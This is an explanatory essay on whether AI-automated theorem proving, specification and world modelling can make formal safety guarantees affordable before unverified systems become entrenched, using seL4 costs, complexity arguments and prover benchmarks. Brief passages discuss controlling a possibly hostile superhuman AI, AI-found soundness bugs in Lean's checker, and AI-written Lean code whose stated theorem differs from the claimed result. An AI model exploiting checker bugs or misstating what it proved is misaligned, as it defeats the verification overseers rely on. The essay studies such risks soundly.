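# Whether AI-automated proving and modeling will make safety guarantees affordable in time

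## The bet and the ideas it depends on

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement, with a computer checking each step of the proof. Engineers use it on chip designs, operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. A proof covers every input the requirement mentions, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification has stayed rare because specialists have had to write most of the proofs, and for anything larger than a small program the work has cost more than most buyers would pay. Since about 2023, some AI researchers have bet that AI will do this work instead. They hope AI will do it cheaply and soon enough for society to demand mathematical guarantees for its software, and eventually for AI systems, before unverified versions have spread too far to replace.

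### A program of one line

A program can compute the absolute value of a whole number x, meaning its distance from zero, by returning −x if x < 0 and x otherwise.

Before anyone can verify it, somebody has to write down what it ought to do. That requirement, in a formal language, is the specification. Writing r for the result, a sensible one is:

*For every whole number x: r ≥ 0, and either r = x or r = −x.*

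Without the part after "and", a program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy the remaining condition, r ≥ 0, and a proof of this would be valid but useless.

The proof has two cases because the program does. If x < 0, the program returns −x. Changing the sign of both sides reverses an inequality, so −x > 0, and the specification allows −x as a result. Otherwise x ≥ 0 and the program returns x, which already meets the specification. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so this short proof covers infinitely many inputs.

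People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. It contains a proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof. The checker only compares each step with a fixed list of logical rules. If the programmer had typed "x < −1" by mistake, the program would return −1 for the input −1. The second case of the proof would then start from x ≥ −1, no rule leads from there to x ≥ 0, and the checker would reject the proof at that line. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

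*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a general procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E and outputs yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. In the example above, S is the line of code, Φ is the specification, and E is only the assumption that x is a whole number.

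That assumption can make the proved program return a wrong answer. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The negative of the lowest value does not fit, and on most machines, trying to compute it returns the same negative number. The proved program therefore returns a negative absolute value for one of about 4.3 billion possible inputs. The proof contains no error, but it covers ideal arithmetic rather than the 32-bit arithmetic the machine performs.

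### Trusting a proof from an untrusted source

The case for handing this work to AI starts from the idea that proofs are harder to find than to check. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out that a proof is a string of symbols, and that the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. Checking a candidate takes time proportional to its length, and a checker for the MetaMath system fits in 300 lines of Python. They also note that splitting a problem can greatly reduce the search. If a search through 2⁴⁰ candidates (about a trillion) splits into two independent searches through 2²⁰ each, only about two million candidates remain.

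So people can leave proof search, which is finding a proof once the specification and the model are fixed, to an AI prover they have no reason to trust. The prover may guess or even try to cheat, but as long as the checker is sound, a bad attempt only wastes computing time.

This only works if the checker is small and separate from the search. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains Robin Milner's classic design, in which a theorem is a protected type of data that a program can create only by starting from axioms and applying rules of inference. A sceptic still has to trust the core that enforces this, because it outputs nothing that an outsider could recheck. Other proof assistants write the finished proof out in a small core language. The guide *What is the kernel?* quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, who says this lets users ignore any bugs in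 the search and rely on the checker alone. Lean works this way, and outsiders have written their own checkers for it.

In November 2026 the arrangement was tested on an extreme case. Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read it in a day, but a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis; dozens of people had compiled the code without errors; two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the vetted one; and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. One of those checkers took about 28 minutes to check the entire proof, according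 to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Two of the four grounds concern what the theorem states rather than whether the reasoning holds, and the statement needs real checking when an AI wrote the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that Lean code from an AI carries real information only after some tests. According to a passage from the essay reposted by theHigherGeometer (2026), OpenAI had released 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers announced a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code was one of the paper's corollaries. For proofs from a possibly dishonest source, the Lean reference manual recommends that users write the statement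 themselves and use a separate tool to compare it with what the code proves.

### What stays in the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people take it to mean. In proof-carrying code, a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, by Appel, Michael and colleagues, includes the logic, the definition of safety and the checker in the trusted base for such code. A proof about a running machine also depends on the model of that machine and on the hardware.

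The checker can fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's checker. By their own account, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug allowed a proof of any statement. An independent checker, nanoda, lacked this bug but had recently had another, and a single malicious proof could exploit both, according to the same notes.

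*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, though Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit one unless somebody asked it to. In response, he built a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The community ran it and one other such checker on the Riemann proof. Even a verified checker depends on some assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume*, by the developers of the formally verified operating-system kernel seL4, lists the consistency of the underlying logic as one, and notes that an inconsistency would create a bigger problem for mathematics than the loss of one kernel's proofs.

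People can reduce the risk of a faulty checker by writing several, comparing them, and verifying one. Nobody has an equivalent remedy for a faulty specification. A second program cannot settle whether a specification captures what people wanted, because that exists only informally, in their heads and documents. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a UK research programme built on the bet, Nora Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and their surrounding assumptions as proof search scales up.

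### Four claims

The bet is easiest to judge as a chain:

1. AI makes proof search cheap.
2. AI makes specifications and world models cheap too. (A world model is a formal description of how a system's surroundings behave, and any proof of the system's safety is relative to it.)
3. The savings reach systems that matter, and not only small or convenient ones.
4. All this happens before entrenchment, the state in which people rely on unverified systems so widely that replacing or verifying them becomes very costly.

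Neither of the two founding papers sets the bet out in this order, but both need most of it.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide making proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They observe that machine learning already discovers algorithms better than people do for many purposes. They want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. Writing the code and the proof is the hard part. People did both for seL4, but only with what the paper calls "gargantuan effort", and AI would have to do the same quickly and at scale. AI may write the code and the proof, but never the proof checker. They envisage graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesisers that would not operate without a valid proof. Most deployed programs would not be neural networks,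 which look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would write ordinary code, or researchers would extract the algorithm from a trained network.

The paper goes further and calls this the only path to controlling a superhuman AI. Its argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem. Under that theorem, any statement that holds in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some way to violate it must exist, and a hostile AI may find it. But the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists. It doesn't limit the proof's length or the effort needed to find it, and the bet is about that effort. The theorem also applies to a mathematical description of the machine, which may leave out what an attacker exploits.

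They were already worried about timing in 2023. An AI that can turn its own black-box knowledge into readable code might need to be as capable as a human across the board, and some researchers think that would be too late because the guarantees are needed before such an AI arrives. Ammann's worry, which is closer to the fourth claim above, is that AI agents produce software faster than anyone can verify it and that the gap is growing.

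The second founding paper has seventeen authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the idea its name and its definition. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings and should cover every future effect that bears on safety;
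- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable and should express society's own choices about risk;
- a *verifier*, which shows that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

An appendix defines this formally. A policy π is a rule that turns the AI's past observations and actions into probabilities for its next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the designers may not know the right probabilities. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates a range for that number. The system qualifies if the range lies inside a permitted set. If ψ were the probability of a fatal accident, the permitted set might be everything below one in a million.

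"Guarantee" here covers more than proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which provides no quantitative assurance, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. They place fuzzing, which tests a program on very many automatically generated inputs, between the two. They consider only the guarantees at levels 8 to 10 strong. Level 9, a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, includes machine-checked proofs of any length.

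For physical systems, the verifier may rely on a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check and whose existence implies the desired property. Lecture notes from MIT treat proofs in Lean as certificates in this sense. Ammann's standard example is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as a system moves and so shows that the system must settle down. If a thermostat halves the gap between actual and desired temperature every minute, the square of the gap is a Lyapunov function because it is never negative and drops to a quarter of its value each minute, which takes one line to check. Finding such a function by hand is hopeless for a neural network that controls a power grid, and Ammann hopes to train AI to find it.

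The 2024 paper makes the first two claims of the chain almost explicitly when it discusses cost. It says that strong guarantees impose "a very high burden" even for simple software because they take highly specialised labour, but that AI might automate much of that labour. AI could also propose specifications, criticise them and produce cases in which two candidate specifications disagree, and language models could write world models as programs. Once good specifications and methods exist, each new AI system should cost far less to verify than the one before. The paper presents these claims as expectations, some of them supported by early prototypes.

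### Three targets

Evidence about the bet can concern a software component, a whole computer system, or the effects of an AI system on the world. The DNA synthesiser, which both papers discuss, illustrates how much these three differ.

The component might be the routine that checks each order against a list of forbidden sequences. Its specification is short, its inputs are strings of letters, and a proof that it never lets a listed sequence through is like the absolute-value proof, but longer.

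If the requirement is instead that the machine as a whole never makes a listed sequence, the proof must also cover the operating system, the update mechanism, the processor and anyone who can reach them. A flawless routine doesn't help if an attacker can bypass it, or if another part of the program alters the order after the check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. Verified components can still be very valuable inside an unverified system. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. But proof effort has historically scaled poorly with size, so being able to verify components with little effort does not by itself make it easy to verify whole systems.

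People want nobody to fall ill because of what the synthesiser makes, and no list of sequences can express that requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues write that without a world model, a verifier can handle only specifications that relate inputs to outputs, whereas safety usually concerns outcomes. The world model would have to connect molecules with disease. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

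Moving from a single component to a whole system can make the specification easier to write but the environment harder to model. Seshia and colleagues observe that nobody knows how to specify formally what recognising a pedestrian means, while "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write down for the whole car. Verifiers traditionally handle an unpredictable environment by including more behaviour in the model than can really occur, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for people, whose conduct is too complex to predict. Seshia and colleagues had warned that in city traffic this produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. No car is provably safe if the model lets other drivers do anything, because one of them might ram it. Excluding ramming from the model avoids this problem, but the guarantee then holds only while nobody rams the car.

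Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. First, they argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. Second, an AI that could reliably execute dangerous plans would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The third reply is right, but it is a reason to prefer this method to its rivals, not evidence that the assumptions are true. The second reply shows at most that a good model could exist somewhere inside a capable AI, which is far from having a model that people can audit and a verifier can use at an affordable cost.

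Allowing for the model's uncertainty makes a guarantee more accurate but can make it much weaker, as a simple formula in the paper shows. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, even with a sound proof, this lower bound falls from 99.9 per cent to about 37 per cent if ε rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

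## Economic theory: when a guarantee becomes affordable

### What seL4 cost

The best record of how much work a guarantee took before AI comes from seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. Its developers reported in 2009 that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and that the proof, with its supporting libraries, had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The proof took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann calculates in *Prediction* (2025) that this is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines. The team did not verify the start-up code or 600 lines of assembly, and it assumed the compiler and hardware worked. These figures therefore measure the work of verifying one software component, though everything else on the machine depends on it.

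About nine of the 20 person-years went into work that later projects could reuse, such as proof tools, libraries and frameworks for reasoning about programming languages. The other 11 went into the proof of seL4. The specifications took much less time. The main one, which describes what each kernel operation should do, took four person-months. A second, more detailed one took three, because the team generated it from a Haskell prototype. That prototype had taken about two person-years, and the C code took two person-months.

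Eight of the 11 person-years went into showing that the detailed specification allows nothing that the main one forbids. Showing that the C code allows nothing that the detailed specification forbids took less than three. Four-fifths of the effort in the longer stage went into invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that stay true whatever operation the kernel performs. The team proved more than 150 of them, including one that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type.

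CompCert, a verified C compiler, had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq by 2009, and about six person-years and 100,000 lines by 2018, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

The seL4 developers expected a second verified kernel to take much less work than the first. They estimated six person-years for the proof and eight in total, while a standard estimating tool put an ordinary kernel of that size at four. They also cited a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for a demanding government security certificate, which would have come to $87 million for seL4. On these estimates, long before AI could write proofs, a verified kernel would have taken twice as much labor as an unverified one and cost far less than a certified one. Verified kernels stayed rare anyway, so the cost of a proof cannot be the whole explanation. A shortage of people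 who can write such proofs is probably part of it. Kleppmann guesses that there are a few hundred in the world.

### How far cheaper proofs can cut the total

Someone who wants a guarantee pays for several kinds of work, and an AI prover does only one of them.

| Cost | What it pays for | At seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Writing the requirement in a formal language | Seven person-months for two specifications |
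| Modelling | Describing the programming language, the machine and its surroundings | Part of the nine person-years of reusable equipment; the team only tested its handling of caches |
| Redesign | Changing the code to make a proof easier | 54 changes to the C code |
| Proof search | Finding the proof | Most of 11 person-years |
| Checking | Running the proof checker | Computer time |
| Human review | Comparing the specification with what people want | No separate figure |
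| Upkeep | Repeating the other work after each change | One person-year for a single change to under 5 per cent of the code |

Set the whole cost at 1 and let proof search make up a share p of it. If AI makes proof search k times cheaper, that share shrinks to p/k, and the other 1 − p stays as it was. The new total is:

*(1 − p) + p/k*

Suppose proof search is 80 per cent of the cost of a guarantee and becomes a hundred times cheaper. The total falls to 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of the original, so the guarantee is about 4.8 times cheaper. A further tenfold improvement in proof search would make it 4.98 times cheaper, and free proofs would make it 5 times cheaper. If the hundredfold improvement comes with a threefold fall in the remaining costs, the total is about 0.075 of the original, and the guarantee is about 13 times cheaper. This calculation is Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to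 work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole program.

The 80 per cent is only an illustration, and the seL4 accounts support quite different values. Excluding the reusable tools and the code, the guarantee took 11 person-years of proof and seven months of specification, so p is 95 per cent and free proofs would make the guarantee 20 times cheaper. But that counts all 11 person-years as proof search, when the team also spent some of that time changing the specifications. In the first stage alone it made about 300 changes to the main specification and 200 to the detailed one, and about half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. If a quarter of the 11 person-years went into such repairs, p drops to 71 per cent and free proofs would make the guarantee at most 3.5 times cheaper.

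So the limit depends on how much of the work called proof is actually specification and design. On *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of verification tasks from systems written in Rust, the best models of the time could prove most individual functions once someone had specified each one. The researchers had no evidence that the same models could break a whole project's goal down into the right specification for every function. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) names specification as the first of two bottlenecks where the cost of verification concentrates.

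AI can do some of this other work too, and the early reported costs are low. *SpecAgent* (2026) puts the model fees for its AI-written specifications at about 62 cents, and *Specula* (2026) reports a median of $57 for building and checking formal models of a system. Donaldson (2026) writes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that coding agents are now very good at the engineering needed to connect a verifier to real code, with its odd language features and build systems. Researchers used to avoid that work because universities gave little credit for it.

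The cost of human review is harder to cut. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) observes that generative AI has lowered the cost of producing candidate proofs but not, by itself, the cost of trusting them. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes security software for which AI agents wrote the code, specifications and proofs, at a supervision cost perhaps 20 to 40 times below that of manual work. The paper identifies checking the specification against the published standard as the main task left to people. Suppose review is 5 per cent of the original cost and AI makes everything else a hundred times cheaper. The guarantee becomes about 17 times cheaper, and review makes up 84 per cent of the remaining cost. Cutting review to save more money would remove some of the assurance that the guarantee is meant to provide.

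Donaldson cites a study of large software proofs, including seL4's, which suggests that proof length grows with the square of statement length. If effort is proportional to proof length, making proof search a hundred times cheaper lets people prove statements only ten times as long for the same money. Dividing a system into ten independent parts, each with a tenth of the statement, would cut the total proof length to a tenth. But Donaldson also quotes members of the seL4 project, who found that the interfaces between parts are "rarely small or stable". The study measured proofs written by people, and AI provers may produce a different pattern. Until someone shows that they do, the price of proving one component is a poor guide to the price of proving a whole system.

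For software that changes often, maintaining the proof may matter more than producing it in the first place. When the seL4 team added a system call that combined several existing ones, the code took a day and the proof less than a week. A harder change, which gave programs a new kind of single-use permission to reply to a message, altered less than 5 per cent of the code but broke many invariants. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, which the team put at 17 per cent of the original effort. One such change a year would roughly double the total proof effort in six years. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had argued in 1979 that a modified program might be no easier to verify than a new one.

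The bet looks better under the formula here, because repairing a proof is mostly proof search again. Donaldson sees growing evidence that language models are good at it. If so, counting upkeep over the life of a program raises p, at least where the specification stays the same while the code changes. The seL4 developers pointed out that verification also removes the need to fix implementation bugs later, since the code has been proven to have none.

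No cost breakdown like seL4's exists for a guarantee about an AI system's effects on the world. If modelling took most of the money and proof search only a fifth, free proofs would reduce the cost of the guarantee by a factor of only 1.25. Making the guarantee affordable would then depend almost entirely on the second claim of the bet, that AI also makes specifications and world models cheap.

### Who pays for the bugs

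Cheaper proofs will make verification more common only if the price falls below what somebody will pay. Kleppmann argues that verification is rare because, for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of the proof that would eliminate them. Once AI makes the proof cost less than the bugs, verification becomes ordinary practice. He also suggests that developers undervalue proofs even now because users bear the cost of bugs.

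That second point deserves more weight than Kleppmann gives it. Suppose a proof costs $500,000 and would prevent bugs with an expected cost of $1 million. The proof is worth buying for society as a whole, but a developer who bears a tenth of the loss would be spending $500,000 to save $100,000, and will refuse. If AI made proof search a hundred times cheaper, with p at 80 per cent as before, the price would fall to $104,000 and the developer would still refuse. A law that made the developer pay 60 per cent of the loss would make the proof worth buying at the original price, without any help from AI. At the new price, 11 per cent would be enough. Liability rules and cheaper proofs can therefore substitute for each other, and anyone forecasting how much software people will verify has to consider both.

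The benefit of a proof is also hard to measure. The developers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, compared the cost of verification with a 2020 estimate that poor software quality cost the US economy $2.08 trillion that year. But a proof would prevent only part of that loss, because a product can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing. The benefit also excludes bugs that a cheaper method would have caught. Donaldson moved from formal verification to fuzzing about a decade ago because fuzzing found real bugs in programs of millions of lines, which formal methods could not handle. AI could reduce the value of a proof by improving testing, which would leave fewer bugs to prevent, or increase it by helping attackers find the remaining bugs, which would make each one more damaging. The net effect is uncertain, and it surely differs between a photo editor and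 a cryptographic library.

Kleppmann gives another reason to expect AI to make proofs more valuable. AI-written code has to be reviewed, and he would rather have a proof than a human reviewer. A proof can then save the cost of review as well as the cost of bugs. People still have to read the specification, so the saving on review depends on how much easier it is to read than the code. At seL4, the main specification was about a third as long as the C code when both were expressed in the same notation, and it used simpler concepts. That saving is useful but modest, for a specification that describes the kernel's behaviour completely. A narrower requirement, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own", is far shorter but leaves correspondingly more of the code unreviewed.

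*AI with Authority* goes further and reports that verification saves at least as much as it costs when work proceeds at AI speed, because an agent that learns immediately which step is wrong wastes less effort on code it must discard. Verification would then be a way of producing software rather than an added expense, and comparing its cost with the cost of bugs would matter much less. The claim is based on a project built around formal methods from the start, so it is weak evidence about companies with millions of lines of existing code and no specifications.

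Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that fully automatic proving would arrive within a few years, and that the difficulty would then move to writing specifications. He still considers this progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, which the seL4 figures support. He also calls errors in AI translation between ordinary and formal language "a manageable risk", but offers no evidence. He guesses that culture will soon hold verification back more than technology does. The developer who refuses at $104,000 suggests that incentives could hold it back too, even among people who understand what proofs can do.

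### The objection from worst-case difficulty

A long-standing theoretical objection is that proof search is too hard in principle ever to become cheap. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Most interesting questions about programs with unlimited memory are undecidable for the same reason. Such questions are decidable for a system with finitely many states, because a computer could examine each state in turn, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combined states.

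Searching only for short proofs is also hard, because the number of candidates still grows exponentially with their length. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then all such searches could be done quickly. Lance Fortnow makes this connection in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they are right, no AI can find proofs quickly in general.

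The objection is correct about the general problem, but nobody who builds software has to solve it. A company that wants a verified sorting routine needs only one sorting program that somebody can prove correct, and it can discard any program it can't prove. Programmers also tend to have a reason for thinking their code works, and that reason is often most of a proof.

An example from Dafny's developers shows how small the missing step can be. A program computes the whole-number square root of N by starting with r = 0 and adding 1 to r while (r + 1)² ≤ N. The specification requires that, at the end, r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². Dafny can prove this only after someone supplies the invariant r² ≤ N. The invariant holds at the start because 0 ≤ N. Each pass preserves it because the program adds 1 only after checking that the new square does not exceed N. The loop stops when (r + 1)² > N, which is the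 other half of the requirement. Anyone who understands why the program works could suggest the invariant, and a machine can check it at once.

Donaldson's hunch is that proving is more like ordinary programming than like solving an NP-hard problem, which is one at least as hard as any whose solutions are quick to check. The record supports him. The worst-case argument applied to the seL4 team as much as it applies to an AI, yet the team found its proof without any fast general method. Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that computers were a long way from filling in the details of one of his informal proofs. Less than five years later, AI models were finding the proofs themselves, and their progress did not depend on P = NP.

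Worst-case difficulty still limits fully automatic tools, which work without hints about why a program is correct. Donaldson doubts that AI changes much here, since even a clever language model cannot reduce the number of states in a system. These tools also rely on solvers that can fail after a harmless edit, such as renaming a variable. Engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that this brittleness got worse as their verified authorisation software grew, until it delayed releases. AI agents may take over the tedious work of getting the solver to succeed again, which would lower the cost of upkeep but not make the underlying problem easier.

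In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many claims of worst-case difficulty. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three holds". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and the result has a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI announced its own refutation that month.

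The result removes a reason for pessimism. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, and these have lost their support, although Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they may still be true. P versus NP remains open, and the new method does not extend to every problem whose solutions are quick to check. In Fortnow's example, translating the travelling-salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

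The new algorithms do not make programs any easier to verify. The exponent in OpenAI's version grows like n · log log n / √(log n), which is slightly slower than n. Ignoring constant factors and using logarithms to base 2, it is still three quarters of n when n is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the constants included, OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use, which learns a new condition from each dead end. The discovery is better evidence for the bet than the algorithm is, because an AI found a proof that specialists had failed to find for 27 years, without having a fast general method for finding proofs.

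The objection still mostly holds where nobody knows why a system works. Programmers write a sorting routine with a reason to expect it to work, and an AI prover can look for that reason. Nobody supplies such a reason when a large neural network is trained, and a true statement about the network's behaviour may have no proof short enough to find.

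## Tests on mathematics: how far automated proving has come

Mathematics is a convenient place to test AI provers because many theorems have known proofs and a proof checker can grade every attempt without human help. The results are evidence about the first claim of the bet, that AI makes proof search cheap, and about part of the second, since AI now also translates informal mathematics into formal language. They do not directly concern any of the three targets. A theorem is most like a software component with a very short specification.

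### How an AI prover works

An AI prover starts from a formal statement with a placeholder where the proof should go. For example, to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n from 0 upwards, a language model might begin with induction, which means proving the claim for 0 and then showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Lean accepts this step and returns two goals. The goal for 0 is trivial. The other is to show that (n + 1)² + (n + 1) is even, given that n² + n is. If the model tries to rewrite the expression as (n² + n) + (2n + 1), Lean returns an error because the two expressions differ by 1. The model might then try (n² + n) + 2(n + 1), which Lean accepts. The remaining step is to show that this sum of two even numbers is even.

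Current provers can repeat this loop for days. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version built at Meta. The model edits a Lean file, and after every edit Lean returns the errors and the goals still open. The model can also search Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalized mathematics, and try out fragments of proof. When it submits a proof, a separate program checks that the theorem matches the original statement and rejects proofs that contain placeholders or added assumptions. After a rejection, a language model summarizes in a note what worked, what failed and which lemmas look useful, and the search continues from the current file. Successful runs lasted up to 95 hours and produced up to 1,123 of these notes.

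Developers can also use the checker to train the model. To train DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which a Chinese AI company released in April 2025, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) began by running their model on problems that earlier versions had failed to solve. They added every proof that Lean accepted to the training data, then repeated the process with the improved model. Later they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. In each round the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 theorems. A candidate earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not, and training made the model more likely to write proofs that had done better than the others for the same theorem. If four of the 32 succeed, the average reward is 0.125, so training strongly favours the four and mildly discourages the other 28. If all 32 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from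 them, so it helped that the team picked theorems that were hard but within the model's reach.

For harder theorems, the team had DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, write a proof sketch in Lean that stated each intermediate claim and left a placeholder for its proof. A much smaller and cheaper model then searched for the missing proofs, and filling them in completed the proof of the original theorem. The intermediate claims also served as easier training problems.

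*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as the pioneer among provers trained by reinforcement learning. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and *Nature* published the paper on it in November 2025, according to Lean's timeline. When given a hard problem, AlphaProof could generate variations of it and train on those to improve its chances on the original, as Ren and colleagues describe.

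*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways a prover working alone fails on a very large proof: statements drift from their original meaning, dependencies tangle, and a repair in one place breaks something far away. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, built a platform on which many agents can work on one theorem without these problems. It stores each statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can change a statement after publishing it. An agent may prove a theorem using statements that nobody has proved yet. Any agent can then work on those statements, and the theorem counts as proved once they all are. Finished results go into a shared library, which agents must search before stating anything new.

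Their running example is the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. If somebody picks more than half of them, at least one picked corner must have √n or more picked neighbours. The proof uses a matrix, a square table of numbers that records which corners are neighbours (with some entries −1 instead of 1), and the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. It splits into three lemmas:

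- Half of the eigenvalues are √n, and the other half are −√n.
- Deleting k rows and the matching columns leaves a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at least the (k + 1)th largest of the original.
- The largest eigenvalue for a set of corners is at most the largest number of neighbours that any corner has within the set.

Removing the unpicked corners deletes fewer than half of the rows, so the first two lemmas imply that the largest remaining eigenvalue is still at least √n. The last lemma then implies that some picked corner has at least √n picked neighbours. An agent can prove any of these lemmas without knowing what the others are for. One agent relied on a false lemma, which another agent disproved, and the first then added the missing condition. Such mistakes waste time but can't make the final theorem false, because a false lemma can't be proved.

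### From 49 Putnam problems to 670

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 82.4 per cent of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection from school-level competitions, with 32 attempts at each, and 88.9 per cent with 8,192 attempts. It solved only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which formalizes problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

In November 2026, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EUREKA*, reported proofs of 670 of the 672 problems that PutnamBench now contains. The average cost was 17 cents per problem, including failed attempts. Their model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has freely available weights, and they gave it no special training for proofs. It ran on a university supercomputer, so the 17 cents is what the same work would have cost at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. Ganguly and colleagues also collected the figures reported for other systems, some of which appear here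 beside DeepSeek-Prover-V2's:

| System | Share of PutnamBench proved | Reported cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7.4% | – |
| Hilbert | 68.8% | $244 (outside estimate) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 86.5% | $300 (outside estimate) |
| AxProverBase | 54.3% | $12.60 |
| Aleph Prover | 100% | $74 |
| Forall | 100% | $3.52 |
| EUREKA | 99.7% | $0.17 |

Developers count costs in different ways, so small differences in the last column mean little, but accounting can't explain a fall from hundreds of dollars to less than one. At an assumed $50 an hour, a specialist who needed only an hour for each problem would cost about 300 times as much as EUREKA. If proof search makes up 80 per cent of the cost of a guarantee, as in the earlier illustration, making it 300 times cheaper cuts the total cost by a factor of 4.9. Free proof search would cut it by a factor of 5. For statements of this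 difficulty, then, AI has already delivered nearly all the savings that cheaper proof search can bring.

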